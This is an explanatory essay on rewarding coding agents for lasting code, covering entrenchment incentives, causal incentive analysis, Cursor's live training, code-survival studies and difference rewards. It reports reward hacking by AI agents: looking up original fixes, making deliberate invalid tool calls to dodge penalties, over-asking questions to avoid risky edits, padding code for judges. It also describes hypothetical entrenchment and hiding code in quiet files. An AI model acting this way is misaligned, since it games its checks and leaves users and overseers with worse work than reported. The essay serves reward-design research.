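# Rewarding coding agents for lasting code quality without rewarding code that is hard to remove

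## Why paying for code that survives rewards code that is hard to remove

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software on request. It reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns a set of changes. Companies train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the result into a number (the reward), and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most rewards in use measure code on the day the agent delivers it. But most spending on software comes after delivery, so an obvious idea is to measure later and reward the agent for every month its code stays in place. This gives the agent a reason to write good code, since projects tend to remove bad code, but also a reason to write code that is hard to remove.

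### Training, tests and code review

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one commercial coding agent is trained. The training program picks a coding problem, has the model attempt it several times, scores each attempt, and updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The reward depends on whether the code works, how succinct it is, and how well it follows software engineering principles. Cursor also adds smaller rewards for coding style and communication.

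Training adjusts the model's weights according to how each attempt compares with the other attempts at the same problem. *RePO* (2025), a paper on a refinement of the method, gives the usual formula, in which an attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). Suppose the model attempts one bug four times. Two attempts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other two fail and get 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing attempts have an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, even if one of the four is much better built. Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so magnifies tiny differences in behaviour when all the attempts in a group are equally correct.

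The tests usually come from past human work. To change a shared codebase, programmers submit a set of proposed changes called a pull request. A maintainer, who is responsible for the codebase, reviews it and decides whether to merge it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen language-model team, explains how to turn merged pull requests into training tasks. Qwen's pipeline separates each one into the fix and its tests, restores the codebase to its state before the fix, and gives the agent the original problem. A script then runs the tests and returns pass or fail. Qwen keeps a task only if the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

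A coding agent rewarded for passing tests is scored when the tests run, before any maintenance cost has arisen. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an estimate by Barry Boehm that maintenance accounts for around 70% of the total cost of software. If an agent copies the same rule into three files, the tests pass. Six months later, somebody changes the rule in two of the files, misses the third, and loses an afternoon to the resulting bug, which has no effect on the agent's reward.

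Even when code is first written, passing the tests may not show that the agent solved the problem as intended. The agent may have engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. On three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, Qwen's unmonitored agent both passed the tests and used a forbidden shortcut, such as looking up the original fix, in an average of 28.57% of attempts. After Qwen added a monitor that penalised such shortcuts during training, the figure fell to 0.56%, and the share of problems that the agent solved without a shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The agent may have learned to take shortcuts because they passed more often during training. Attempts in which it retrieved a ready-made solution were only 4.32% of the total, but 72.34% of them passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts.

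### What a survival reward pays for

A survival reward grows with the time an agent's code stays in a codebase without being changed or deleted. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measures this time for each line of code, from when a maintainer merges it to when a later change alters or deletes it. Companies track similar measures over shorter periods. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports, as a product result, that a new model for its coding assistant, Copilot, brought 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Rahman and colleagues found that whether agents' code outlives human code depends partly on how survival is measured.

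Rewarding code for surviving draws on the decisions of people who work with it, and nobody has to define good code in advance. But survival is a rough guide to quality even before anyone trains on it. *Will It Survive?* treats the modification of a line as neutral, since people also modify code to extend it. A reward that stopped at the first edit would penalize an agent for code that colleagues found worth building on. The paper also warns that stable code may simply be in parts of the system that people rarely change.

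A maintainer may leave code alone because it is good, or because removing or replacing it would take too much work or break too much else. Entrenchment means making code harder to remove or replace than its usefulness justifies. When agents are rewarded for code that survives, entrenchment is a form of reward hacking, and it is hard to notice because the code works and the tests pass.

Ordinary design choices can make code hard to remove. Imagine a module (a self-contained part of a program) that calculates prices for an online shop. If sixty other places in the program call its internal functions directly, whoever replaces it has to check and perhaps edit all sixty. If those places all used a single agreed entry point, there would be only one place to check. Shared state, meaning values that several parts of a program read and write, is harder to untangle. If the module keeps the current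 discount in a variable that the checkout and the email system also use, a replacement has to update that variable at the same moments as the old module did, or something will break far from the code that was changed.

Undocumented behaviour is harder to spot. For example, the module might happen to return products in alphabetical order, and the invoice page might have come to rely on that. Whoever replaces the module then learns about the ordering only when the invoices come out wrong. Data formats are another obstacle because they outlast the code. If the module has written two years of orders to disk in its own format, deleting the module leaves those orders unreadable until somebody writes a converter.

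All four also appear in code written in good faith. A module can have sixty callers because sixty parts of the program need it, and a private data format can be the fastest one. The definition of entrenchment therefore includes a clause about usefulness, since a penalty based only on how hard code is to remove would fall on some of the best code in a project. A maintainer looking at a single pull request often can't tell whether the code is useful or entrenched.

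### Two modules over twelve months

In a made-up example, an agent can write either a clean module or a tangled one for the same job. The clean module gives the project 10 points of value a month, and removing it subtracts 12 points. The tangled one gives 9 points a month, and removing it subtracts 60. From month 7, a better module is available that gives 14 points a month. The project switches to it if the extra value over the remaining six months is greater than the points lost by removing the old module.

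| | Clean module | Tangled module |
|---|---|---|
| Value per month | 10 | 9 |
| Removal cost | 12 | 60 |
| Gain from switching at month 7 | 6 × (14 − 10) = 24 | 6 × (14 − 9) = 30 |
| Project's decision | replace | keep |
| Months survived | 6 | 12 |
| Value delivered while in place | 60 | 108 |
| Value to the project over the year | 60 + 84 − 12 = 132 | 108 |

The project is 24 points better off with the clean module, but the agent's code lasts twice as long with the tangled one. If both attempts are in one training group and the reward is months survived, the average reward is 9 and the standard deviation is 3. The clean attempt then gets an advantage of −1 and the tangled one +1, the same advantages that failing and passing attempts got in the earlier example. Training will make tangled modules more common even if the model isn't scheming, as long as it sometimes produces one.

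The project is right to keep the tangled module at month 7, because removing it would leave the project with 54 + 84 − 60 = 78 points for the year. The agent caused the loss earlier, when it wrote the module.

In general, a module survives month 7 when its removal cost is at least 6 × (14 − its monthly yield), so one more point of monthly yield protects it as well as six more points of removal cost. The clean module's author could make it last the full year by raising its yield from 10 to 12, which would give the project 144 points, or by leaving the yield alone and raising the removal cost from 12 to 24, which would give the project 120. The survival reward is 12 months either way. This encourages quality, but an agent can earn the same amount by adding callers, which is probably easier than making a module 20% more valuable.

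Rewarding the agent for the value its module delivers each month, instead of for time in place, still favors the tangled module, which earns 108 to the clean module's 60. The total is value per month multiplied by months in use, so a module still earns more by staying longer. With a removal cost of 60, a tangled module survives the year if it yields at least 4 points a month, and it out-earns the clean module if it yields more than 5. But it is better for the project only if it yields more than 11, so between 5 and 11 the reward favors the worse module.

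The sum leaves out the 84 points from the module's successor, minus the 12 points for removing the module. If an agent is rewarded only for its own module, that difference doesn't affect its reward.

The example depends on its assumptions. If no better module ever appears, both modules last twelve months and earn the same survival reward, while the sum of value correctly ranks the clean one higher, 120 to 108. If the maintainers planned more than twelve months ahead at month 7, the extra 5 points a month would outweigh the 60 points lost to removal, and they would replace the tangled module too. Entrenchment increases the survival reward when something better comes along and the maintainers can't justify the work of switching to it, which is not rare in a field where the tools improve every few months.

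### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a coding agent with a reward for the long-run survival of its code and found that the agent wrote code that was hard to remove. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts the rewards into five types: execution (does the code compile and pass tests), similarity to a reference answer, retrieval of the right material, test coverage, and human or learned preference. None of the five measures how long code lasts. One likely reason is that a twelve-month survival reward arrives when the company has probably moved on to a newer model, whereas test results are available at the end of the attempt.

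So the case against survival rewards rests on incentive analysis. The closest evidence comes from reports like Qwen's that trained agents adopt shortcuts that earn reward. Cursor also saw training affect the delivered code. Its model began to write long chains of reasoning into code comments, and the company added further rewards when it saw such behaviour. But looking up a fix is rewarded within a single attempt. Making code hard to remove would be rewarded months later, and only through people who have many other reasons to keep or drop a module. A signal that noisy might teach an agent little. How strongly a real agent would respond is unknown.

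### A test for control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for incentives using a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (here, the reward) and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. A control incentive is an agent's incentive to influence a variable because its reward depends on that variable. More exactly, suppose an agent is acting optimally, and one variable is changed to the value it would have had under some different decision. The change carries through to the reward, while the agent's actual decision affects everything else as before. There is a control incentive on that variable if the expected reward changes for every optimal way of acting.

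Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. A diagram admits an incentive if some choice of numbers consistent with its arrows produces that incentive.

The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system may get more clicks by making users more emotional and easier to predict. The proposed redesign instead rewards the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts. Changing the user's opinions then brings no reward, but the system still has an incentive to find posts the user would like.

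For a coding agent under a survival reward, the diagram has two paths worth drawing:

- code written → removal cost → months in place → reward
- code written → quality → months in place → reward

Removal cost and quality both satisfy the criterion, since the diagram has a path through each. But in the twelve-month example, where the only choices are the tangled and clean modules, the survival reward creates a control incentive on removal cost and none on quality. The optimal choice is the tangled module, with a reward of 12. If its removal cost fell from 60 to the clean module's 12 and its yield stayed at 9, the project would replace it at month 7 and the reward would drop to 6. If its removal cost stayed at 60 and its yield rose to the clean module's 10, the project would still keep it and the reward would still be 12.

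The criterion can identify a control incentive but not its direction. Suppose the agent's reward were the project's whole value for the year. The best choice would be the clean module, with a reward of 132, and raising its removal cost to 60 would lock it in and cut the reward to 120. The agent would still have a control incentive on removal cost, but it would be an incentive to lower it. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and an analyst who leaves out an arrow will miss any path that runs through it.

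The test doesn't cover side effects either. An agent may write tangled code because it is quick to write, even if the diagram has no path from removal cost to reward. Cutting the path stops the project from rewarding the tangle but doesn't guarantee clean code. People can use the test without settling what goes on inside the model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its behaviour, from control incentives, which concern whether optimal behaviour would gain or lose from control over a variable. It shows that the two share graphical criteria.

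### Removing the incentive or relocating it

A designer can break the path from code to reward by changing how the reward is computed, without changing the agent's environment. For example, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring the agent as if a variable had its default value. Other designs change who judges the code, when they judge it, or what they compare it with. Any of these designs may remove the incentive to entrench code, but it may also relocate that incentive, meaning that the new reward closes one route from entrenchment to reward and opens another, or opens a route to a different harm.

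Suppose a project keeps the survival reward but penalizes the agent for every outside caller of its module. The agent can then give the module a single entry point and a private data format, which the penalty doesn't count. Removal still costs 60, and the module still lasts the year. The recommender has a subtler version of the same problem. If the model that predicts clicks was trained on users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, posts again affect the reward through opinions, this time through the predicted clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

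A reward meant to prevent one harm has already led agents to cause a different one. Web page code can run without errors and still produce an ugly or broken page, so Qwen based its reward on models' judgments of the source code and screenshots. The agents learned to raise their scores by writing increasingly long styling and script code. Qwen then switched to a judge that operates the page in a live browser and scores what happens, and padding the code no longer raised scores.

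Each design can therefore be judged by which paths through removal cost it cuts, which it leaves, and which it adds. In the repair from the twelve-month example, the agent collects its module's value for as long as the module is in use. This adds a direct path from quality to reward, which helps somewhat, because the tangled module must now yield more than 5 points a month to beat the clean one, whereas 4 was enough under the plain survival reward. But the repair cuts no paths through removal cost, which still determines how many months the module stays in place, and the reward is still multiplied by that number.

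## Cursor's live training and what the persistence of code measures

Cursor already tracks how much of its coding agent's code stays in place, though over far shorter periods than the twelve months in the example. It also trains the agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Together these come close to a survival reward, but Cursor doesn't say in its account of the training that persistence is part of the reward.

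### Training on users' reactions

Much of Composer's reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions. Besides the rewards for working code and good style, Cursor's report on Composer 2 describes penalties for misusing tools, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished, and a penalty for effort. Effort, x, is a weighted sum of the text that passes through the session, the tool calls and the turns. The penalty is

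C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for instance, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 cost another 2, and the next 7 another 2. This pushes the model to be quick with easy requests while leaving it room to work for a long time on hard ones. But the penalty counts only Composer's own effort and ignores the effort of whoever changes the code next. An agent that spends extra time untangling a module loses points unless the rewards for style and engineering make up for it.

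The user is the hardest thing to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor avoids this problem by training on real sessions. Cursor records how people respond to the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model), collects billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process), and turns the responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, runs its benchmarks to check that nothing has become worse, and releases the new checkpoint.

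The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints a day. This speed means that users are reacting to the same version that the training adjusts, or nearly the same. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on reactions to an older version would raise the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy and needs large batches.

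Cursor A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users and comparing what happened. Agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. In the post, Cursor doesn't give baseline rates or specify how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

Heule and Katz define a similar measure, Keep Rate, in *Continually improving our agent harness*. It is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. A low Keep Rate suggests that users had to fix the agent's work or ask the agent to fix it.

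Both posts use persistence as a measure of the product. Jackson and colleagues write that users' responses become rewards and that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes, but they don't name persistence as a reward. A reinforcement learning course by Daily Dose of Data Science goes further than Cursor's own post and gives kept edits as an example of Composer's reward. If persistence wasn't part of the reward, the 2.28% rise is some evidence that training on other reactions made the edits better. The evidence is weaker if persistence was rewarded, because the model was then trained to increase it directly.

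### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit the live reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests the model makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make one on purpose when it was likely to fail the task and thereby avoid a negative reward.

Suppose the reward is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the model has a 20% chance of success. An honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and a broken call gets 0, so the model gets more reward on average by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

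In a second, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less, so the company changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate. The post doesn't describe the new function.

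A persistence measure that is a fraction, such as Keep Rate, has the same weakness. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and users keep 80. If it skips the 20 riskiest edits, half of which users would have kept, its score rises from 80% to 87.5% (70 of 80), but users get 10 fewer useful edits. An agent rewarded for code that survives could likewise decline work that somebody is likely to revise.

Cursor's earlier live training of Tab, its autocomplete model, shows how to check for this. Cursor reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the model dropped mostly suggestions that users didn't want. The Composer test results don't include the number of edits, so nobody outside Cursor can do the same calculation for the 2.28%.

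Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated test just gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each hack becomes a bug report. That seems right for the two hacks they describe, since a user notices when the agent keeps asking questions, and the drop in editing was visible in Cursor's data.

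It is much less convincing for entrenchment. A user who asks for a pricing module and gets one that works but is tangled has no reason to complain that afternoon. If a colleague struggles to replace it six months later, Cursor could by then have shipped more than 800 further checkpoints, and the colleague may not know that Composer wrote the module.

### What an hour of feedback covers

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so it has little to gain from entrenchment, because most of what makes code hard to remove builds up later. An hour after delivery, a new module has few callers beyond those the agent gave it, and the user can often restore the previous version of the files. Even the tangled module from the twelve-month example might take almost no work to remove in its first hour.

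So a short window mostly keeps the difficulty of removing code from affecting the reward, and some safety researchers propose short optimization horizons for similar reasons. Some effect remains because an edit spread over thirty files is harder to back out than an edit to one, especially if the user has already started building on it. The short window also gives the agent no reason to make code easy to remove, since the clean and tangled modules get the same reward if they look equally good to the user for an hour.

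Code can also persist because nobody has read it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports, from Cursor's data, that the share of Cursor developers who let agents create commits (saved sets of changes) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in one month in 2026. As that share grows, an edit that stays in place becomes weaker evidence that somebody approved of it.

Most maintenance happens outside the window. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues looked at files that agents' pull requests had changed and that somebody later changed again. Of those later changes, 15.1% came within a day of the merge and 33.1% came after more than a month. Short-term gains can even come with long-term problems. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) cite a study by He and colleagues of 807 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor. Development sped up at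 first, but the code became more complex and drew more warnings from automated checkers, and development eventually slowed.

Cursor expects its window to grow somewhat. Jackson and colleagues write that as agents take on longer tasks in the background, users may return only every few hours or less often, and will then judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Stretching the window to months would be much harder. Cursor reports in its announcement of Composer 2.5 that it is already difficult to work out which of the model's actions earned the reward when one session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. After six months, the reward would also depend on what other people had done to the project.

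### Code that lasts for months

A longer window would be useful if code that lasts for months tends to be good code. The best evidence on how long agents' code lasts comes from open-source projects, where the agents weren't rewarded for its survival. Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until somebody changed the line or 2025 ended, which allowed at least five months of follow-up for every line. They were testing the suspicion that agents' code is disposable, in that projects merge it quickly and soon rewrite it.

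They found no sign of this. When each pull request had equal weight, agents' lines had a hazard ratio of 0.83 compared with human lines in the same repository (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). This means that at any given moment, an agent's unchanged line was 17% less likely to change than a human's. By the end, 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed.

The weighting matters because a few pull requests are enormous. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project where one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The share of code changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When the researchers weighted every line equally in the real data, the hazard ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

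The difference also took time to appear. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days and 0.65 after 90 days, so a company that measured persistence over two weeks would have seen no difference between agents and humans. Copilot and OpenAI's Codex were the two agents behind the difference, and projects merged most of their code later in the year than the human code, which may explain some of the result. When the researchers compared code from the same repository and month, the ratio for human-supervised agents was 0.96, though few months had both kinds of code.

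None of this shows that the code was better. Code may stay unchanged because its bugs haven't surfaced, so Rahman and colleagues also classified the commits that did change code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code. This small difference counts against hidden bugs as the reason code stayed unchanged, at least over the months they observed.

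### Quiet files

Whether code gets changed again seems to depend more on the file it is in than on what the code contains. Rahman and colleagues took 6,661 files that agents' pull requests had changed and tried to predict, at the time of the merge, whether anyone would change each file again. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models that used the words in the code scored about 0.70. A simpler model that used only the file's size and how often people had changed it in the previous three months scored 0.78.

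The models that read the code were also poor at picking out which lines would change. Ranking the lines by length worked about as well.

Rahman and colleagues' later re-analysis, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, supports the same conclusion. Lines in files that the pull request itself had created lasted considerably longer than other lines in the same repository (hazard ratio 0.57), as did lines in test files (0.59).

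An agent could therefore earn a survival reward by choosing where to put its code. Suppose it writes a new discount rule for the online shop. The rule belongs in the checkout file, but people edit that file every week, and somebody will probably change the rule while rewriting the lines around it. If the agent instead puts the rule in a new file, or in an old file of helper functions that nobody opens, the rule may last for years, but the next programmer to change the discounts will have to find it first.

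This differs from entrenchment, because the rule might take only a minute to delete once somebody has found it. A penalty for code that is hard to remove would not affect it. Dead code, which no part of the program uses, is an extreme case, since it is easy to remove but may stay in a project for a long time.

The studies don't show how much an agent would gain from this trick. A file may go unedited because nothing in it needs to change, and a discount rule that the shop revises every month would still be edited often in its new file. The trick works best for code that people would otherwise have tidied up or merged with other code while working nearby, and such changes often improve a codebase.

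### How measurement changes the result

The re-analysis, from November 2026, asks how far the finding depends on the method. Rahman and colleagues list nine choices that any such study has to make:

- how to follow a line through later changes
- whether to include generated files and copies of other people's code
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or whole pull requests
- what counts as a modification
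- how to tell why somebody made it
- whether to compare code across projects or only within them
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to keep watching
- how to identify who made the change

They then ran 88 versions of the survival analysis on the same code. Half covered human-supervised agents (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), and half covered Devin, an agent that developers give whole tasks to.

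In 42 of the 44 estimates for human-supervised agents, the agents' code lasted longer than human code, and the difference was statistically significant in 24 of those. One estimate was significant in the opposite direction, but it came from a method that tracks lines by their line number, and a manual check found that only 35.9% of the modifications this method reports are real. So the finding that these agents' code lasts longer holds, although most of the effect comes from Copilot.

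The evidence that people modify Devin's code sooner than human code depends on how the researchers calculate uncertainty. One commit in their data restyled 128 of Devin's lines at once to satisfy an automatic style check. Treating every line as independent counts this single decision as 128 pieces of evidence. On that basis, 15 of the 22 analyses that compare code across projects show people modifying Devin's code sooner. Allowing for lines in the same pull request changing together reduces the number to 9. Allowing for this across a whole repository reduces it to 3, no more than Rahman and colleagues got by shuffling the labels at random.

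None of the 22 analyses that compared code only within projects showed a difference. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so differences smaller than threefold could have gone undetected.

A company that rewarded agents for code that survives would have to settle most of these questions before training, and its answers would determine what the agent learns. One pull request contains 41.7% of Devin's lines in the study, and projects changed only 4.8% of those lines. If the reward counted surviving lines, that pull request would have accounted for about half of Devin's total reward, which would encourage agents to write more lines.

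The reward would also have to account for agents that revise their own work, because a simple survival reward would penalize them for improving code they had just written. Humans made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code, but Devin made 85 of the 88 commits in which an agent modified Devin's code, typically within three days of the merge.

Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five other studies to their own data: those by Xia and Miller, Popescu and colleagues, Kraishan, Sawada and colleagues, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

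| Study | Published result | Similar design, re-run by Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Agent and human lines last about equally long, but agents' lines get more bug fixes and other repairs | No overall difference; the result on repairs depends on how software classifies the commits |
| Popescu and colleagues | Over three weeks, human code lasts longer than every agent's | True of Claude Code and Devin, but not of Codex or Copilot; within projects only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
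| Kraishan | Over 90 days, Claude Code's, Copilot's and Cursor's work needs fewer follow-up commits than human work | True of Copilot; no agent differs once the analysis accounts for the project |
| Sawada and colleagues | Humans do about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents created | Humans do 88.2% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Within 30 days, agents' pull requests are more likely to need a fix | No significant difference, but for any modification instead of fixes only |

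The disagreement over repairs matters most for a survival reward. Xia and Miller followed code in 182 repositories and found that agents' code had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reversals. Each increase of 10 percentage points in a project's share of unreviewed merges was associated with roughly 6% more maintenance of agents' code.

In the re-run, a classifier based mainly on keywords gave a hazard ratio of 0.68 for repairs, so agents' code seemed to need fewer. Labels from language models gave 1.37, close to Xia and Miller's result, but neither ratio was statistically significant. If Xia and Miller are right, agents' code lasts as long as human code but needs more repair, and a reward based on survival would score both the same.

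## Difference rewards and the choice of replacement baseline

A survival reward scores an agent by what happens to its own code, regardless of what the project would have had from another author. A difference reward accounts for this by taking the result with the agent's contribution and subtracting the result with a default contribution in its place. The subtracted result is the replacement baseline, which for a codebase is the outcome that another author's code would have produced. The agent gains nothing by entrenching its code if the designer fixes this baseline before the agent writes anything. If the designer works out the baseline later, with the agent's code already in place, the agent can gain even more from entrenchment than under a survival reward.

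### Subtracting a default

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed difference rewards at NASA for systems in which many agents learn at once. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, define the reward as

D = G(z) − G(z with the agent's part replaced by a default)

where z is everything the agents do and G is the value of the whole system. Suppose an agent switches from one action to another and G rises by 5. The second term contains the default in either case, so it doesn't move, and D rises by 5 as well. An agent that raises its own D therefore raises G, as long as nothing in the second term depends on what the agent did.

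Rewarding every agent with G would align their interests just as well, but the subtraction removes much of the other agents' effect on the reward, so each agent can see its own. Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a bar with 168 simulated customers, each of whom picks one night a week. A night with x customers is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six customers. A seventh customer lowers the night's value from 2.21 to 2.18, so the difference reward for turning up is about −0.03. An equal share of the night's value would be +0.31, and customers rewarded that way crowded the bar and lowered the total value over time. Customers rewarded with G eventually found the best arrangement, but took more than 30 times as long as customers with difference rewards.

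The default affects how well agents learn but not whether D and G agree. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari allow any subtracted term that depends only on the other agents' moves. In one of their tests, 100 simulated people each chose three of four music formats. A default of choosing no formats gave worse results than a default of choosing all four.

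They also describe a variant that needs no hand-picked default, the "aristocrat utility". It subtracts the average of G over the agent's own possible actions, so an action gets positive credit if it beats the agent's usual mix. That average changes as the agent learns, which might seem to break the rule that the baseline can't depend on the agent. But it doesn't depend on which action the agent happened to take this time. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, show why that is enough. Training changes the model's weights in proportion to the reward, so the average effect of subtracting b is proportional to

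Σ π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b · ∇Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and ∇ measures how a quantity changes with the weights. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the subtraction has no effect on the average weight update. It can only change how noisy the learning signal is.

### Learned and replayed counterfactuals

The second term of D describes something that didn't happen, so somebody has to simulate it or estimate it. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, estimate it. Their method, COMA, trains a "critic", a neural network that predicts the total future reward Q(s, u) when the agents take the joint action u in situation s. An agent's credit is

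A = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) · Q(s, u with the agent's own action replaced by u′)

COMA uses the aristocrat utility with predictions in place of outcomes. It needs no extra simulations and no default action. In the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and could see only its surroundings, COMA did significantly better on average than other methods of the same type.

Simulation is more accurate where it is possible. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) uses a simulator that can return to any moment of a fire. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. After each step, the simulator reruns the step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting. That agent's credit is the amount of burning it prevented in that step.

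Moghaddasi measured success by a burn score, which is the time each cell burned, up to a cap, averaged over the map. Agents that shared a single team reward ended with a score of 26.6%. Difference rewards reduced it to 20.9% and did better in all eight pairs of training runs that shared a random seed. A cruder individual reward, which counted the cells an agent treated on or next to the fire, reached 24.7%. Giving each agent its own reward therefore accounts for some of the gain, but the cruder reward also credited two agents for treating the same cell and gave credit for work that saved nothing.

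Using the same random events in both runs was essential. When Moghaddasi gave the two runs independent events in a test under earlier rules, the variance of the credit became 934 times larger. Almost half the credits (46.9%) were negative, even though firefighting in this simulator can't make a fire burn more.

Learned credit did no better than the shared reward, with a burn score of 27.0%. Four of the COMA-style critics predicted the team's total reward well (R² above 0.9, where 1 is perfect), yet the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. The size of the credits may be harmless, because training rescales them, but each critic also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A built-in limit on the agents' action scores had made half of the learned-credit runs stop learning, which makes the comparison less reliable,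 although removing the limit didn't help. A model trained to predict how software projects turn out would probably have similar trouble. It could forecast a project's year well from the size of the team and still be badly wrong about what one module contributed.

An exact rerun doesn't guarantee a useful credit either. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained three agents to describe the left, right and central regions of a chest X-ray, and a fourth to combine their notes into a report. In one version, every agent received the final report's score. In another, each regional agent received the difference between that score and the score of a report written without its notes. The difference reward did slightly worse, with lower results on all three clinical measures on both datasets. On one dataset, a measure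 of correct clinical findings was 0.518, compared with 0.556 for the shared reward.

Baba and colleagues' explanation is that the combining agent never works with a region missing in real use. The difference in scores therefore reflects both how useful the notes were and how well the agent copes with a missing region. Coping badly would raise the credit for good and poor notes alike, and raising all credit by the same amount doesn't change what an agent learns. So if the explanation is right, the damage probably came from the noise that the second report added. The published scores have no error bars, so the gap between them might also be partly due to chance.

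Results for a pair of language models on mathematics problems are mixed too. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) had one model write out its reasoning and a second give the answer. They credited the first model with how much the pair improved on the second working alone. On the test set closest to the training problems, this beat a shared reward for all four base models, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. On a set of competition problems, one of the four fell from 57.5% to 45%.

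The wildfire study is the best evidence that difference rewards can improve learning, because it held the learning algorithm fixed and its credit assignments could be checked. None of these experiments involved code that someone later has to remove.

### A baseline fixed before any code exists

In the twelve-month example, the clean module gives the project 132 points for the year and the tangled one 108. Suppose the designer picks a reference module that yields 8 points a month and whose removal subtracts 12 points. The project would replace it at month 7, because the gain of 6 × (14 − 8) = 36 points is more than 12. The project's value for the year with the reference module is therefore 48 + 84 − 12 = 120 points.

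The designer sets the baseline at 120 before the agent starts. The clean module then gets a credit of 132 − 120 = +12 and the tangled one gets 108 − 120 = −12, so the agent gets the most credit by writing the module that is best for the project. If the clean module's removal cost rose to 60, the year's value would fall to 120 and the module's credit would fall to zero.

The clean module comes out ahead because G counts the 84 points from the successor and the points lost in switching to it, not because of the subtraction. Subtracting a baseline doesn't correct flaws in G. If G counted only the value that a module delivers while it is in place, the tangled module would still come out ahead, with a credit of 108 − 48 = 60 to the clean module's 60 − 48 = 12.

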